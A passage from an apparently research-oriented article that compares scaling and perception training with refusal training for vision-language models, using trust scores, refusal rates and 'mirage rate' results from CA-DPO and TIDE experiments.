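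These gains came from better language models, more data and longer reasoning as well as better perception. DRVEXO's accuracy had been 58.3% under tighter limits on reply length, although several other settings also changed. Models can answer some MMMU-Pro questions without seeing the picture, so some of the improvement may have little to do with vision.

### A larger model or a model that refuses

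Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, so we can roughly compare making a model more capable with teaching it to refuse. The table again gives trust scores.

| Version | A-OKVQA | GQA | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, original | 57.1 | 19.3 | −30.6 | 25.6 |
| 13 billion parameters, original | 57.9 | 23.6 | −27.6 | 35.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, CA-DPO | 62.1 | 33.8 | −4.0 | 35.0 |
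| 13 billion parameters, CA-DPO | 63.4 | 33.2 | −6.4 | 40.0 |

The smaller model with CA-DPO beat the original larger model on three benchmarks and nearly matched it on MMBench. The gains from using a larger model and from adding CA-DPO also overlapped. CA-DPO added 9.4 points to the smaller model's MMBench score but only 4.0 to the larger model's. Its benefit was also about five points smaller for the larger model on GQA and MMMU, but about the same for both models on A-OKVQA.

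Some overlap is expected, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors that refusals could replace. But nearly doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 5.2 percentage points, so this is a modest test of greater capability, and a method aimed at perception could do better.

### Questions that accuracy can't help with

On unanswerable questions, a model can reach the highest possible trust score, 0, only by refusing. Wang and colleagues measured refusal rates on VizWiz's unanswerable questions, VQAv2-IDK and BeyondVisQA. VQAv2-IDK contains questions that at least two annotators answered with "I don't know" or similar words, and the questions in BeyondVisQA require information that the image doesn't contain.

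| Test | Original, 7 billion | Original, 13 billion | Refusal fine-tuning, 7 billion | CA-DPO, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz, unanswerable | 9.0% | 9.6% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| VQAv2-IDK | 2.8% | 2.6% | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| BeyondVisQA | 25.5% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 67.8% |

On the first two tests, the larger model refused hardly more often than the smaller one, but training the smaller one to refuse made it do so far more often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) similarly found that explicitly training text-only models to abstain was more effective than scale alone. The relation between accuracy and abstention can also vary with the type of question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that more accurate models abstained more on underspecified maths problems, but less on questions about events after their training data ended.

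Adding unanswerable questions changes the exchange rate between accuracy and refusal. Suppose that a share u of users' questions are unanswerable, that the smaller LLaVA-1.5 with CA-DPO refuses 70% of those, and that it does as well on the rest as it did on A-OKVQA. With λ at 1, a model that never refuses would then need this accuracy on the answerable questions:

a = ½ × (1 + 0.621 + 0.70 × u/(1 − u))

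This gives 81.1% if there are no unanswerable questions, 84.9% if they make up 10%, and 89.8% if they make up 20%. If more than about 35% of questions are unanswerable, even a model that answered every answerable question correctly would score lower than LLaVA-1.5 with CA-DPO. A photo-description service for blind people might well receive many unanswerable questions, because users can't check whether the camera is pointing at the right thing. A service that reads scanned invoices would probably receive fewer.

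### The closest thing to a direct test

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* comes closest to a direct comparison. Its method, TIDE, has one stage that tries to make the model use the image and another that teaches it to decline. The paper also reports results for each stage alone.

The first stage, called grounding, trains only the connector between the image encoder and the language model. Each question comes with five candidate sets of images, only one of which is correct. If s₀ is the similarity between the question and the correct set, and s₁ to s₄ are its similarities to the others, the loss is

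L = −log( exp(s₀/0.2) / sum of exp(sₖ/0.2) over all five )

If all five similarities are equal, the loss is log 5, or about 1.61. If the correct set has a similarity of 0.5 and the others 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.90. The model receives no answers during this stage.

In the second stage, the model sees each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different field. It learns to answer when the image is the right one and to decline in the other three cases.

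The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL did on 1,028 MMStar questions after training on other data. The mirage rate is the share of blank or wrong images that the model treated as if they supported the question.

| Training | Mirage rate | Accuracy with the right image | Refusals with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.0% | 56.3% | 0.7% |
| Grounding only | 67.9% | 45.1% | 1.0% |
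| Learning to decline only | 7.3% | 58.8% | 0.4% |
| Both | 5.2% | 56.7% | 2.7% |

Almost all of the improvement came from learning to decline. But the experiment doesn't fairly test better perception, because the grounding stage lowered accuracy by 11 points. That stage never uses the accurate and inaccurate replies that RLHF-V and similar methods train on. The experiment also used a single training run.

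With grounding, the connector's output did help to identify unsuitable images. When the researchers added a simple filter that rejected images based on their similarity to the question, the grounded model's mirage rate fell to 3.2%, though its accuracy was only 42.1%. Without the filter, the model usually answered even when the image was unsuitable.

In another experiment in the same paper, closer to ordinary capability training, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL only on questions with the right image and the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but the mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. By these figures, with λ at 1, the training raises the trust score only if fewer than about 20% of the images are blank or wrong. With λ at 3, the limit is about 13%. Most services probably receive far fewer bad images than that, so the training would still raise their score on average,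 but users would find the new errors hard to notice.

Training on all four kinds of image gave an accuracy of 51.8% and a mirage rate of 6.1%. When given the right image, the model still refused 22.2% of questions, which the paper treats as a drawback. But compared with the model trained only on right images, its share of correct answers was 4.4 points lower, while its share of wrong answers was 17.8 points lower. It would have the higher trust score even if every image were the right one.

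Without this training, larger models in the same family had lower mirage rates. On the paper's main test, the rate was 45.0% with 7 billion parameters, 38.6% with 32 billion and 28.1% with 72 billion. The full method reduced the smallest model's rate to 9.4% on average, well below the largest model's.

### Which approach removes which error

The best choice depends on which errors a model makes. The table combines these results with the evidence on perception, reasoning and refusal training.

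| Error | Better perception or reasoning | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a visible detail, such as the number of tagged suitcases | Can replace the error with a correct answer | Can replace it with a refusal, if the model can tell that it may be wrong |
| Lacking a fact, such as the name of Drummond's sitter | Helps only if training or a search supplies the fact | Can replace the error with a refusal |
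| Making a mistake in a chain of reasoning | Often helps in mathematics, less reliably elsewhere | Can help, but most of the evidence comes from text |
| Mentioning an object that isn't there | Greatly reduces these errors, partly by making the model name fewer objects | Little direct evidence for descriptions |
| Answering a question with a false premise or missing context | Can help the model notice the problem, but doesn't ensure that it declines | Greatly increases refusals |
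| Answering without the right image | Training only on correct answers can make this worse | Works if the training includes blank and wrong images |

The condition in the last row matters. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, one version learned to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image, but its training included no blank or wrong images. Its mirage rate was 77.3%, much higher than the untrained model's. InBoL's shuffled pairs include wrong images, but Wang and colleagues don't report a test with blank ones.

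### The missing experiment

A fair test would compare four versions of one recent multimodal model: one trained for better perception and reasoning, one trained to refuse, one trained for both, and one with neither kind of training. All four should get the same carefully tested instruction that they may decline to answer, because a prompt alone can produce many refusals.

The version trained with both approaches should learn perception and reasoning first. The researchers should then relabel the questions before teaching it to refuse. The order can matter a lot. When *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* put the grounding stage last, Qwen2.5-VL's mirage rate on MMStar was 41.5%, compared with 5.2% in the usual order.

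The experiment should use several error penalties, such as 1, 3 and 9, and train separate refusing versions for each. Rescoring one cautious model at all three penalties would not show how well a model trained for each one could do. The two versions without refusal training can be reused at every penalty, so with two refusing versions per penalty there would be eight models.

Each version would need several training runs, because a lucky result from a single run could easily look like an advantage of one approach. In four runs of TIDE on the same model, accuracy with the right images ranged from 45.7% to 52.6%, and needless refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%.

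The test should include ordinary answerable questions, closely matched unanswerable ones, and questions with blank or wrong images. Researchers should publish the number of correct answers, refusals and errors for each group, so that developers can choose the mix of questions and the penalty that suit their users.

Besides ranking the four versions, the experiment could measure how far the two approaches fix the same errors. If S is a version's score at a given penalty, then

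overlap = (S with refusal training − S with neither) − (S with both − S with better perception and reasoning)

If the overlap were near zero, refusal training would help the better model as much as the original. If the overlap equalled the whole benefit of refusal training, the better model would gain nothing from it. On answerable questions, results from the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 suggest an overlap between these extremes, at about five points on three of the four benchmarks. On unanswerable questions, the overlap should be close to zero unless better perception also makes the model decline to answer.
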